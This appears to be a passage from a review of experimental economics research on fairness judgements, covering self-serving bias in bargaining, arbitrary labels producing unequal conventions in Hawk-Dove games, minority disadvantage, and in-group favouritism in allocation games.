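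Before they bargained, the students privately said what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair division of the 2,050 points. An arbitrator who ignored the quiz would give the winner 50 per cent, and one who cut both claims in proportion would give the winner 67 per cent. If everyone had picked whichever rule gave them more, winners would have said that the winner should get 67 per cent, and losers would have said 50. In fact, winners said 64.0 per cent on average and losers said 61.6, a difference small enough that it could fairly easily have been due to chance.

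Even the losers rated their own general knowledge as above average, so they were not unusually modest, and they were more inclined than the winners to put the quiz results down to luck. But few of them concluded that the quiz should count for nothing.

Their behaviour largely matched their judgements. The average agreement gave the winner 60.5 per cent, and only 11 per cent of agreements were even splits, although even splits are almost universal in similar experiments without prior claims. Disagreement about fairness also delayed agreement. Pairs with compatible judgements took 435 seconds on average to agree, while pairs took 737 seconds when the winner thought the winner deserved a larger share than the loser thought the winner deserved.

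Both sides asked for more than they thought fair. Winners who made an opening offer had privately called 66.7 per cent a fair share for themselves, but asked for 71.6 per cent. Losers who made one had privately called 61.1 per cent a fair share for the winner, but offered 52.4 per cent. Their private answers therefore did not simply repeat their demands.

Some students may also have used arguments they didn't believe. About half of the 28 messages in which losers brought up fairness or entitlement argued for an equal split, although hardly anyone had privately called an equal split fair. The few who had could have sent all of these messages, but it seems more likely that some senders were making excuses.

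In a control experiment, 22 other pairs answered the question about the arbitrator before taking the quiz. They did not yet have a side, so they were in much the same position as the spectators who divided fruit between Jones and Smith. Those who later won said 61.8 per cent on average, and those who later lost said 62.3. With these answers as the baseline, knowing the result seems to have raised the winners' idea of a fair share by about two percentage points and barely changed the losers'.

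These early judgements did not predict how individual students bargained, but judgements made after the quiz did. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people become committed to a view of fairness only once they know how it affects them. Alternatively, students who knew the result may have already begun to plan their demands, and this may have affected what they called fair. The control group was also so small that the study might have missed a weak connection.

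Earned claims do not always have such an effect. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments, with more than 1,250 participants in total, that failed to reproduce a well-known finding that proposers offer less when they have earned their role. But earning the right to make an offer differs from earning a claim to a definite sum, which gives both players an obvious number to work from.

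Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, used an imaginary firm like the one in Vienna, where the better performer had previously received 75 per cent of the budget. Most settlements fell between that precedent and an equal split. The researchers gave some of the better performers the power to make a final offer that the other player had to accept or refuse. This power mainly affected who conceded during the bargaining, while the precedent and the equal split shaped what people called fair and what they first offered. In Binmore's experiments on outside options, judgements of fairness seemed to follow bargaining power instead, but subjects gave them after they had played.

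### Choosing a rule before knowing what it pays

If people favour whichever rule pays them more, those who choose a rule in advance should regret it when it turns out to favour the other side. Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, tested this with 114 students in Japan. The students knew they would later do a task moving sliders on a screen, and that the better performer in each pair would get more money to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot, and the pair had to agree on how to divide it, or each would get back only their own contribution.

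Before the task, each student chose one of three rules. Suppose Ann contributes 400 yen and Bob 100, and the pot grows to 2,000.

| Rule | Ann gets | Bob gets | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division: each gets half the pot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Equal gain: each gets back their contribution and half the profit | 1,150 | 850 | 40% |
| Proportional division: shares match contributions | 1,600 | 400 | 35% |

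The students then played eight rounds with changing partners. When partners had chosen the same rule, they saw what it would pay each of them and decided separately whether to keep it. If either refused, they had to negotiate. People kept their rule 74 per cent of the time.

This figure overstates how principled they were, because half of those who had chosen equal or proportional division were on the side their rule favoured. Among pairs who had both chosen proportional division, the person who had contributed less forced the negotiation in 42 of 43 cases. Roughly two thirds of the low contributors in these pairs dropped the rule, including about 90 per cent of those who had put in only 100 yen. Among pairs who had chosen equal division, only high contributors dropped it, about 30 per cent of the time. Equal gain lies between the other two rules, and high and low contributors abandoned it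 about equally often.

Pham and colleagues conclude that people abandon a rule when they see their own share as unfair. The pattern is self-serving, but the students may not have changed their minds about fairness. Nobody asked them again what was fair, and someone who still believed in proportional division might have bargained for more money anyway. Some high contributors also had a financial reason to refuse an equal split. A person who had put in 600 yen could do better with no agreement than with half of a 1,000-yen pot.

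The original choices may not have been impartial either. A student who expected to do well at the task had a reason to choose proportional division from the start. A better test of self-serving judgement would be to ask people again what was fair once they knew their contributions, without rewarding anyone for the answer.

### How strong is the bias?

In Vienna, the quiz affected the students' idea of fairness much more than their own interests did. On average, winners and losers together thought the winner should get 62.8 per cent, almost 13 percentage points more than an equal split, while the two sides differed by only about 2.5 points. In the study by Messick and Sentis, the effects of work and self-interest were closer in size. Even people who had worked the shorter hours thought the other worker deserved $5.29 more than they themselves had received, but those who had worked longer wanted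 another $4.95.

The bias was larger still in the motorcycle case, where plaintiffs in the series of experiments expected the judge to award almost twice as much as defendants did. That figure measures predictions rather than judgements of fairness, so it isn't strictly comparable, but the bias does seem to grow when more is left to interpretation. The Vienna students had a quiz result and two salaries, while the plaintiffs and defendants had 27 pages of testimony and no formula for turning it into a sum of money. Shared rules can keep two sides close when it is clear how to apply them, as in Vienna, but they are much less effective when each side can choose its own evidence, as the unions and school boards did with their lists of comparable districts.

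## Can arbitrary labels create unequal conventions that come to seem fair?

A teachers' union and a school board can each cite real districts that support their case, but a player who draws a red card from a shuffled pack has no such argument for getting more than a player who draws a blue one. If the red players get more anyway, and the blue players come to see this as fair, then a group's practice can shape ideas of fairness even when its members don't differ in effort, need or skill. The economist Robert Sugden, following the philosopher David Hume, argued that people come to approve of their conventions in this way. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, looked for signs of this among 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney.

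### Hawks and doves

The main game was Hawk-Dove, in which two players each choose to be aggressive (hawk) or yield (dove). Another version added a third, cooperative option. The table shows what a player earns in Australian dollars. The players saw only numbers for the options, not these names.

| Player's choice | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove | Opponent cooperates (second version only) |
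|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperate (second version only) | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose nobody can tell the players apart and a share p of them play hawk. A hawk earns −2p + 2(1 − p) on average, or 2 − 4p, and a dove earns 1 − p. These are equal when p is one third. When fewer than a third play hawk, hawks earn more than doves and people switch to hawk, and when more than a third do, people switch to dove. The population should therefore settle at one third hawks.

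Labels remove this balance, because people can treat the two colours differently. Suppose that by chance blue players have been playing hawk against red ones 30 per cent of the time, and red players against blue ones 36 per cent of the time. A red player who meets a blue one now earns 80 cents on average as a hawk and 70 as a dove, so red players become more aggressive. A blue player who meets a red one earns 56 cents on average as a hawk and 64 as a dove, so blue players yield more. Each group's change gives the other more reason to continue, until red players always play hawk against blue ones and blue players always play dove against red ones. The red player then gets $2 and the blue player nothing, but the blue player would lose $2 by playing hawk. When two players of the same colour meet, they can't use colour to decide who yields, so the prediction is still that one third play hawk.

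The cooperative option should make no difference to players who care only about money. Two cooperators get $3 each, but either could get $4 by switching to hawk, so mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium.

### What the colours did

In 24 of the 32 sessions, each player drew a red or blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of everyone. Players then faced random opponents for 32 rounds of each game, and the computer showed them each opponent's colour. After every round it also showed how red and blue players had behaved on average and what each colour was earning. Sixteen of these sessions began with Hawk-Dove and eight with the cooperative version. The remaining eight of the 32 sessions had no colours.

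When participants played Hawk-Dove first, one colour gained an advantage over the other in 15 of 16 sessions, typically about halfway through the game. That colour was blue in nine sessions and red in six, so neither had much of a natural advantage. In all 15 sessions, the same colour stayed ahead in the second game.

When the cooperative version came first, a colour convention appeared in only one of eight sessions. Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis compare this with the 15 of 16 sessions for Hawk-Dove when it came first, but these are different games. When Hawk-Dove came second, a convention appeared in four of eight sessions, so order still had a sizeable effect, though a smaller one. Starting with an option that treated both players equally may have made people less willing to accept an unequal convention. A game with three options may also be harder to coordinate in, and a convention might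 have appeared there too with more rounds.

The theory predicted behaviour less accurately in the sessions without colours. Players chose hawk about half the time, rather than the predicted third. On average, hawks lost about 37 cents a round when Hawk-Dove came first and 60 cents when it came second, while doves earned a little over 60 cents in both cases. Many players seem to have chosen hawk more often than was good for them, although these figures include the early rounds, when people were still learning.

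### The disadvantaged cooperated with one another

The most surprising result came from the cooperative version, in the sessions where a colour convention had formed. The table gives the percentage of meetings in the last 11 rounds that ended in each outcome shown. The rest ended in other combinations.

| Who met | Both hawks | One hawk, one dove | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two advantaged players | 51.2% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
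| Two disadvantaged players | 2.1% | 3.5% | 89.9% |
| One of each | 8.2% | 81.0% | 0.5% |
| Any two players, in sessions with no convention | 22.1% | 5.6% | 8.2% |

The advantaged players kept taking from the disadvantaged but fought one another, while the disadvantaged earned most of their money by cooperating among themselves. As a result, average earnings in the second game were nearly equal, at 77 cents a round for the advantaged and 70.5 for the disadvantaged.

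This cooperation took time to develop. Over all 32 rounds, two disadvantaged players both cooperated in only 29 per cent of their meetings. That doesn't quite fit with the 89.9 per cent, since the overall rate would then be about 31 per cent even if nobody had cooperated earlier. But both figures imply that cooperation was rare at first and very common by the end. If the disadvantaged players had come out of the first game with an idea of what they were owed, we might expect them to have cooperated sooner.

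Expectations can't fully explain the cooperation. In every round, players predicted their opponent's move, and each correct prediction improved their chance of winning an extra $10. When disadvantaged players expected another disadvantaged player to cooperate, they cooperated too in 830 of 841 cases, although playing hawk would have earned them a dollar more. Advantaged players who expected cooperation from one another cooperated in only 20 of 81 cases. Since the two colour groups responded differently to the same prediction, something besides money must have mattered to at least one of them.

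### How fairness enters the explanation

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis suggest that players of the two colours had come to feel entitled to different amounts. They start from a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, in which people enjoy repaying kindness with kindness. An opponent is kind if their choice gives you more than you are entitled to. Rabin takes a cooperator's entitlement to be $1, the midpoint between the −$1 she gets against a hawk and the $3 she gets against another cooperator. If both players cooperate, each gets $2 more than this entitlement. Dividing that $2 by the $4 difference between the two payoffs gives each player a kindness of one half.

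In the model, a player's satisfaction from returning kindness is her opponent's kindness multiplied by one plus her own. When both cooperate, this is 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75. If v is the weight she gives to each dollar, mutual cooperation is worth 3v + 0.75 to her, and playing hawk against someone she expects to cooperate is worth 4v + 0.125. She therefore cooperates if v is below 0.625.

Rabin's model treats both colours alike, so it can't explain why their players behaved differently. The amended model assumes that what players feel entitled to depends on how well they did under the earlier convention. Suppose an advantaged player now feels entitled to $3. When another advantaged player cooperates and she gets $3, she doesn't see this as kind, so she has no reason to give up the extra dollar she could get by not cooperating. A disadvantaged player who is used to getting little would see the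 same $3 as generous.

Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis did not ask the players what they thought was fair. They inferred the amended entitlements from the same behaviour that the entitlements are meant to explain, and they call the argument "at best, suggestive". They mention that the disadvantaged players may instead have come to think of themselves as a group with a common fate.

The results also fit a nearly opposite explanation, that disadvantaged players thought the colour convention was unjust and treated one another equally because the other colour would not treat them that way. The paper opens with Aristotle's remark that the weak are always anxious for equality and the strong ignore it, which suits this explanation better than the idea that the weak had learned to expect less. Their yielding to the other colour is consistent with both explanations, because anyone who expects to meet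 a hawk loses less money by playing dove, whether or not they think the hawk is being fair.

### Equal people, unequal shares

Unequal conventions can also arise when an equal split is on offer, but they don't always. In *On the Origin of Convention*, Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues (1995) asked 172 students at Texas A&M University to divide a dollar without talking. Seven "row" players faced seven "column" players throughout a session. In two sessions, each player chose a 60-40, 50-50 or 40-60 split, and a pair got the money only if both chose the same one. Every pair in the last five rounds of those sessions split the dollar equally.

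The researchers then changed one rule, so that a player who tried to take 60 cents would get 30 cents if the pair failed to agree. The rules were still the same for everyone, but equal division was now risky, and it died out in 11 of the 12 sessions with the new rule. In four of these sessions, eight players met one another at random without being divided into rows and columns, and no convention formed.

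An unequal convention formed in five of the other eight sessions, which had separate row and column players. Once column players regularly ask for 60 cents, a row player gets 40 by accepting, 30 by also asking for 60, and nothing by holding out for an equal split. Someone with firm views about equality would therefore give up 40 cents a round by acting on them. The favoured players in these five sessions earned on average between 6 and 14 cents a round more than the others.

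Some of these conventions were far from complete. In one session, row players accepted 40 cents in only 19 of their 35 choices in the last five rounds, compared with 30 of 35 in another session, where column players chose 60 cents every time. The convention favoured column players in all five sessions, so the labels "row" and "column" may not have been as neutral as red and blue. Van Huyck and colleagues did not try to measure what the players believed.

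Unequal conventions can form even when people don't know that there are two groups. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), students in California played Hawk-Dove continuously for two minutes at a time, switching between the options whenever they liked. Two hawks earned nothing, two doves earned 9 points each, and when a hawk faced a dove, the hawk earned 15 and the dove earned 3. With these payoffs, a single population should settle at two thirds hawks.

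In half the periods, each player's earnings depended on the choices of everyone else in the session. In the other half, the computer secretly divided the players into two populations, and each player's earnings depended only on the other population's choices. The screen showed no labels, and nobody knew which arrangement was in use. With one population, the share of hawks quickly reached two thirds and stayed there. With two, the difference in the share of hawks between the populations grew to about 60 percentage points by the end of a period. With one population, the gap between the same two sets of people was about 23 points, roughly what chance would produce.

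Ideas about what each group deserved could not have caused this separation, because the players didn't know which group they were in. They were responding only to the points they earned. Those in the more dovish population mostly faced hawks, and yielding to a hawk earned them 3 points instead of nothing.

Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq (2023), in *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, found that colour labels do not always create unequal conventions. Their 216 participants in Bologna were labelled red or blue for 15 rounds at a time and chose from 11 levels of aggression, from 0 for a pure hawk to 10 for a pure dove. When both colours had the same payoffs, the estimated gap between the more and less aggressive colour was only 1.2 levels, even at the end of the experiment. When one colour had better payoffs, the gap was 5 levels, and the stronger colour usually gave way. A strong player could be sure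 of 35 points by yielding, while a weak player who yielded might get only 13 and so had little to lose by being aggressive.

The Bologna players had more options than the Sydney players and fewer rounds before their groups changed. They also saw only their own opponents' choices, whereas the Sydney players could see after each round how red and blue players were behaving and what they were earning. A small accidental difference between red and blue players would have been much easier to notice in Sydney, so it could more easily have become a convention.

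### Classes without prejudice

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, so researchers use computer models to study what might happen over much longer periods. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates 100 agents, half with a dark tag and half with a light one. When two agents meet, they play a Nash demand game in which each can demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie. Each agent stores the demands of its 20 most recent opponents of each tag and usually makes the demand that would have done best against them, but sometimes chooses at random.

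Suppose a light agent remembers 20 dark opponents, ten of whom demanded 70 and ten 50. Demanding 70 would have failed every time, and demanding 50 would have succeeded half the time, for an average of 25. Demanding 30 would always have succeeded, so the agent demands 30. Dark agents who meet several light agents like this one will find that demanding 70 works. In some runs, a few early coincidences of this kind led to a lasting arrangement in which dark agents took 70 per cent and light agents 30. In others, light and dark agents shared equally.

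Equal sharing is the most stable arrangement in the very long run, but it can take an extremely long time to emerge. Even in small populations, the change from a class system to equality was so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to measure how long it took. The unequal arrangement, which they call a "discriminatory norm", is only a convention, because their agents have no views about what anyone ought to get.

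One run of the model ended with the dominant agents sharing equally among themselves while the subordinate ones fought. In the Sydney experiment, the dominant players fought and the subordinate ones cooperated. The two games are different, so this doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that real people react to being on the losing side in ways the agents don't.

### Why a smaller group may get less

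When the groups are the same size, chance decides which tag gets more. Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* showed that a difference in size can make the smaller group more likely to get less. O'Connor's *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017) reproduced the result with agents similar to those in the class model.

If 18 people in one group and two in another meet at random, someone in the minority meets a member of the other group about 95 per cent of the time, while someone in the majority does so only about 11 per cent of the time. The minority therefore learns how to deal with the majority much faster than the majority learns how to deal with the minority.

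Learning fast is a disadvantage when people first learn to ask for little. If people can demand 4.5, 5 or 5.5 out of 10, and all three demands are equally common at first, a demand of 4.5 always succeeds. A demand of 5 succeeds two thirds of the time, for an average of 3.3, and a demand of 5.5 succeeds a third of the time, for an average of 1.8. The minority soon learns to ask for 4.5. By the time members of the majority have had enough meetings to learn how the minority behaves, they find that demanding 5.5 works. O'Connor compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so the other has to swerve.

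The effect depends on the size of the possible demands. If they are 2, 5 and 8, they earn on average 2, 3.3 and 2.7 at the start. A high demand now does better than a low one, and the minority is slightly more likely than the majority to come out ahead, though most runs end in an equal split. O'Connor argues that minority disadvantage is still the more likely result in practice. The effect is stronger when people prefer a small certain gain to a larger risky one, when they start out making tough demands on strangers from the other group, or when an unequal custom already exists. But it disappears in some models, including one in which people switch to the best available option at the same rate however much they stand to gain.

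*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) reports a test of the idea on 112 people, in sessions with a majority of six and a minority of two. Players could demand only 4 or 6, and played only against members of the other group. The two groups behaved almost identically in the first 20 rounds. In the last 20 of the 100 rounds, minority members demanded 4 69 per cent of the time, and majority members did so 50 per cent of the time. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and Mohseni and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

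The experimenters removed the equal split because people are so strongly drawn to it, which makes the experiment a poor guide to what happens when an equal split is possible. They also didn't tell the players that there were groups, to avoid stirring up group feeling. This was sensible for testing the effect of learning speed, but it meant that no player could form an opinion about what the minority deserved.

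### From custom to fairness

The colour conventions in Sydney changed what players expected as well as what they did, and their predictions became fairly accurate as the conventions took hold. None of these experiments showed that anyone also came to think red players ought to get more than blue ones. The best indirect evidence is that disadvantaged players were willing to give up a dollar to cooperate with one another, but they could just as easily have done this out of solidarity or a dislike of inequality as because they felt they were owed less.

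These experiments don't show whether people who always lose out under a convention come to see it as fair. The Michigan students said what they thought was fair, but they took turns in the better role. In the colour experiments, some participants were permanently on the losing side, but no one was asked about fairness.

An experimenter could combine the two by letting a colour convention form and then asking players of both colours, in private, how much a red and a blue player should each get. If both colours said the favoured colour should get more, the convention would have become a standard that even the disadvantaged colour accepted. If only the favoured colour said so, self-serving bias would be the simpler explanation. If most players of both colours said the shares should be equal, they would be following a convention they thought was unfair, which they might well do to avoid losing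 $2.

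## Are members and outsiders held to the same standard of fairness?

Players in the Sydney experiment could tell from the colours who was likely to yield. Labels can also mark people as members of one's own group or as outsiders, and people often treat members better. Suppose Ann gives Bob, an outsider, $3 out of $10, but would have given $5 to a member of her own group. She has favoured her group, but she doesn't necessarily have two standards of fairness.

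Ann may think everyone deserves $5 but care more about whether a fellow member gets it, or she may expect members to be generous to her in return. In either case, she could admit in private that Bob, an outsider, deserved as much as anyone else. But if she believes $3 is fair for an outsider and unfair for a member, her standard of fairness depends on the group.

Offers and refusals both mix these motives. In a cleaner test, spectators would learn what a member and an outsider had each done to earn a sum of money, divide it between them, and say what division would be fair. Their choices would have to be anonymous, so that they couldn't expect anyone to repay a favour. If they gave the outsider less for the same work and called that fair, they would be applying a different standard.

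### Klee and Kandinsky

*Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2008) reports an experiment that includes part of this test. It involved 566 people, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, students chose the painting they preferred from each of five pairs, with one painting by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky in each pair. The researchers used these choices to form a Klee group and a Kandinsky group. Members of each group then helped one another, by online chat, to guess who had painted two more pictures.

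Next, the students divided tokens between two other people. Their choices didn't affect their own earnings. When both recipients were members, or both were outsiders, students split the tokens almost equally. When there was one of each, the member got about 66 to 69 of every 100 tokens.

The equal split between two outsiders suggests that students applied the same rule among outsiders as among members. They departed from it only when they could help their own group at another's expense. This looks more like favouritism than a separate idea of what outsiders deserve, although a norm of putting one's own group first would produce the same choices. Nobody had earned the tokens, and the students did not say what they thought was fair.

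In the last part, the students played two-person games with their own money at stake. Chen and Li described the second player's satisfaction as

w × (first player's payoff) + (1 − w) × (second player's payoff),

where w is the weight that the second player puts on the first player's money. Giving up $1 costs the second player 1 − w, and a gain of g dollars to the first player is worth wg. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile if g is greater than (1 − w)/w. The table gives the estimated weights and the gain they imply.

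| First player | Weight when second player has more | Gain that justifies giving up $1 | Weight when second player has less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.474 | $1.11 | −0.008 |
| Outsider | 0.323 | $2.10 | −0.112 |
| Anyone, in sessions without groups | 0.427 | $1.34 | −0.049 |

A negative weight means that the second player wants the first player to have less. By these estimates, a student who was behind would pay $1 to take about $10 away from an outsider. The weight for members who were ahead was indistinguishable from zero.

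Students were also 19 percentage points more likely to reward a member than an outsider for a helpful move, and 13 points less likely to punish a member for a harmful one. Compared with sessions that had no groups, students earned significantly less when they met outsiders, but not significantly more when they met members.

Chen and Li conclude that people are more altruistic towards members of their own group. Their results fit that conclusion well, but in their model, group membership can change only how much people care about each other's money. The model has no term for what each person thinks the other deserves, so they couldn't have detected a different standard of fairness with it. Herz and Taubinsky's data on refusals in Zurich left a similar question open.

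In the main version, only 39 per cent of students ever treated members and outsiders differently in the two-person games. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, point to experimental evidence that such bias may depend more on the individual than on the history or nature of the division between groups. If so, an average weight for "members" combines people who strongly favour their group with people who don't favour it at all, and calling that average a shared group norm would be misleading.

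### Kindness or expectation?

Toshio Yamagishi and Toko Kiyonari, whose work Chen and Li review, argue that people favour members of their own artificial group because they expect members in general to help one another. Their subjects played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by not cooperating. When both players moved at the same time, they cooperated more with members than with outsiders. The difference disappeared when players moved first and believed that the other would respond to their choice. Yamagishi and Kiyonari argue that expectations about the group matter less when people can hope to win over a particular partner directly.

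Expectations of this kind don't easily explain how Chen and Li's second players behaved, because their choice ended the game and nobody learned any results until the end of the session. Chen and Li also ran sessions without the chat, and others without either the chat or the division of tokens between other people. If favouritism were a way of returning help, removing these stages should have reduced it. Instead, the share of students who treated members and outsiders differently rose to 45 per cent without the chat and 56 per cent without either stage. These increases may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that members had to help one another before favouritism appeared.

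With real groups, expectations seem to matter more. Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy used the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a trust game to compare how people in Israel treated Ashkenazic and Eastern Jews. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is increased before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to return. According to Tremewan's *Group Identity and Coalition Formation* (2010), people discriminated because of mistaken stereotypes about how others would behave. Fershtman and Gneezy found no taste for discrimination in the dictator game, where there is no behaviour to predict. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu similarly found that people discriminate more when deciding whether to trust someone than when acting as dictators.

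But mistrust can't be the whole explanation, because people also discriminate when it is too late for the other person to let them down. In *Return on Trust is Lower for Immigrants*, Cettolin and Suetens (2019) had a representative sample of native Dutch people decide how much money to return to someone who had trusted them. They returned up to 12 per cent less to non-Western immigrants than to other native Dutch people. Among those who said they disliked ethnic diversity, the difference was as large as 23 per cent. Participants may have cared less about immigrants, or they may have thought they owed an immigrant less for the same favour. The larger difference among those who disliked diversity makes the first explanation more likely, but it doesn't rule out the second, because people who dislike a group can easily persuade themselves that they owe it little.

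In a larger Israeli project that takes this approach further, *Are All Types of Discrimination Created Equal?*, Feldman, Kricheli-Katz and Porat (2026) had a large random sample of Jewish Israelis play four games with partners identified as women, Arabs, ultra-Orthodox Jews or Mizrahi Jews. A trust game measured mistrust, and another game measured beliefs about competence. The dictator game was meant to capture negative emotions and inclinations towards fairness. Using several games is a good way to separate mistrust from the other factors, but a dictator who gives an Arab partner less may dislike Arabs or may believe that a smaller share is fair, and the amount given doesn't show which.

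Favouritism also depends on who the outsiders are. Chen and Li describe a study of villages in Vietnam by Tomomi Tanaka and colleagues. The Khmer, a poor minority, strongly favoured their own members. Vietnamese villagers and the richer Chinese minority each favoured their own members over the other group, but not over the Khmer. A simple rule that outsiders deserve less would not produce this pattern. The Vietnamese and Chinese villagers may have felt that poorer people had a stronger claim, which would have offset any preference for their own group.

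### Choosing a partner and paying a partner

People can leave outsiders with less money without thinking outsiders deserve less. Tremewan used the Klee and Kandinsky method with students in Frankfurt, who then bargained in threes over 12 tokens worth 50 cents each. Anyone could suggest a division to either of the others at any time, and the round ended as soon as somebody accepted, so a player could be left out entirely. If nobody accepted an offer within 90 seconds, all three got nothing.

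When two players were from one group and the third was from the other, the third earned significantly less on average, largely because the two from the same group more often shared the money between themselves. They may have cared more about each other, but their shared label also made them an obvious pair. Tremewan also suggests that the third player may have seemed to be in a weak position and settled for less.

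The students also divided tokens as dictators, which helped separate these explanations. Those who had one partner from each group gave the outsider less, so the labels had affected preferences as well as coordination. Tremewan finds it odd that artificial groups produced discrimination in a dictator game when real ethnic groups in Israel did not, and suggests that the Israelis may have worried about looking racist. If this is right, people had a norm against favouring their own ethnic group but not against favouring those who liked the same painter. The lack of discrimination in Israel would then reflect what people considered acceptable rather than how warmly they felt towards outsiders.

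An earlier experiment by Holm, which Tremewan describes, separates the choice of a partner from the division of the money. Swedish subjects could propose to share a sum with two people, or a smaller sum with one of them. Those who chose a single partner were more likely to pick someone with a Swedish name, but within the pairs that formed, there was no sign that people with non-Swedish names got a smaller share. We would expect this from people who prefer some partners to others but hold them all to the same standard.

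### Refusals and punishment

If people care more about members of their own group, they should be less willing to hurt them, even after an unfair offer. Chen and Li's students behaved this way. But Chen and Li report that Kendra McLeish and Robert Oxoby found the opposite in simple bargaining games with artificial groups, where responders punished unfair offers more severely when the offers came from members.

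Greater concern for members' payoffs can't explain this. The responders may have been disappointed because they expected members to be generous, or they may have held members to a stricter standard. Suppose Bob refuses $3 from a member and accepts $3 from an outsider. If he expected $5 from the member and $3 from the outsider, the refusal may just reflect disappointment. If he expected $4 from both, a stricter standard for members becomes much more plausible. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by asking responders, before they see the offer, what they expect and what they would consider fair.

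Punishment by third parties removes some of these complications, because the punisher hasn't received a mean offer. Helen Bernhard, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran an experiment of this kind, reviewed by Chen and Li, with people from two clans in Papua New Guinea. One person had 10 kina and could give any amount to a second person, who had nothing. A third person had 5 kina and could spend one or two of them to punish the first, who lost three kina for each one spent. The third person knew everybody's clan and decided how much to spend on punishment for each possible gift before learning the actual one.

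Punishers protected victims in their own clan much more than victims in the other clan, whichever clan the offender came from. Offenders expected a punisher from their own clan to be lenient, and they broke the sharing norm more often when they had one. According to Chen and Li, Lorenz Goette and colleagues also found that people in Swiss Army platoons punished more strongly on behalf of fellow members. The army had assigned people to platoons at random, so a shared background is unlikely to explain the result.

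The punishment did not give the victim any money, so a punisher who only wanted a fellow member to be better off had no reason to pay for it. This is some of the better evidence that the moral rule itself applies differently to members and outsiders. Still, a punisher might agree that it is unfair to give an outsider nothing, but consider it the other clan's job to punish it. People could also have punished out of anger on behalf of their clan, or to discourage others from mistreating it. If the punishers had also rated how fair each gift was, it would be easier to tell whether they had two standards or one that they enforced selectively.

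### When people have earned the money

In these experiments, the money mostly came from the experimenters, so no recipient had a stronger claim than another. When recipients have contributed unequally, equal and proportional division produce different splits, so researchers can see which rule people follow. *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2016) reports the closest existing test of whether that rule depends on the group.

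The subjects were 432 students in Los Angeles and Osaka, and most spent six minutes preparing letters for mailing. Each letter earned $1 or 150 yen. The researchers matched fast workers with slow ones and pooled each pair's earnings. In one condition, a spectator who received a fixed fee divided the money. In another, one of the two workers divided it and never learned who the other was.

The third condition created groups. Two workers met and spent up to five minutes deciding how much of a larger pot to keep and how much to send to another pair, whom they never met. One member of each pair then divided the pair's money between the two of them. Konow and colleagues compared each individual decision with an equal split, with shares in proportion to the letters prepared, and with taking everything. The first three columns of figures in the table show which of these the decisions were closest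 to. Konow and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the decisions, and the last two columns give the share these lines predict for a worker who prepared 30 or 70 per cent of the letters. When the decider was one of the workers, this is the share the decider kept.

| Who divided the money | Proportional | Equal | Everything | Share after preparing 30% | Share after preparing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
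| Spectator | 81% | 19% | – | 30% | 68% |
| Worker with an unknown partner | 57% | 30% | 13% | 44% | 71% |
| Worker who had met the partner | 45% | 49% | 6% | 44% | 63% |

Spectators followed the proportional rule closely in both countries. Workers with an unknown partner followed it less consistently. Those who had prepared few letters kept far more than their proportional share, which could reflect a belief in equality or self-interest. But those who had prepared many kept only slightly more than spectators would have given them.

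In the fitted figures, fast workers who had met their partners kept eight percentage points less than fast workers who had not, while slow workers kept the same amount in both cases. If meeting had only made people care more about the partner, both fast and slow workers should have kept less. If it had only made them favour equality, fast workers should have kept less and slow workers more. Neither explanation alone fits the slow workers' result, so both changes may have happened at once.

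Konow and colleagues attribute their results to a difference in moral rules. In their view, people apply the principle of proportional reward impartially, while equality is a norm of personal relationships that matters more as people get closer. If they are right, standards of fairness depend on groups, and someone could sincerely call the same split fair between strangers and unfair between friends.

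The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The fitted line rose by 0.67 points for every extra point of contribution when partners were unknown, and by 0.47 when they had met. With standard errors of 0.14 and 0.07, the difference could easily be due to chance. Partners who had met the decider also knew who had divided the money, so a fast worker may have divided it more equally to avoid looking greedy, without changing her mind about what was fair.

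The size of the pot also mattered. For workers who had met, the fitted line gives each about half of a very small pot, whatever they had contributed, but shares roughly proportional to their contributions when the pot is twice the average. Konow and colleagues compare the small pots to restaurant bills, which friends often split equally to avoid working out exactly what each person owes. The comparison also suggests that some people who choose equality are being polite, and would divide larger sums proportionally.

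Among workers who had met, allocations did not differ significantly between same-race and different-race pairs. Only the 44 decisions in Los Angeles involved people of different races, so the study could have missed a modest effect of shared race.

The division between pairs is the experiment's only direct evidence on outsiders. On average, the pair in charge kept 59 per cent of the pot, although its members had prepared only 46 per cent of the letters. The average share kept was 64 per cent in Los Angeles and 54 per cent in Osaka. Five of the 48 pairs kept everything. The published version, *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2020), concludes that people who have met treat each other more equally and behave more selfishly towards outsiders.

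But individuals with an unknown partner kept 57 per cent on average, almost as much as the pairs did, so much of what looks like bias against outsiders may be ordinary self-interest. The pairs also knew only the total number of letters the four people had prepared, not the number each side had prepared. They could not have followed the proportional rule, so their choices can't show that they had one rule for members and another for outsiders.

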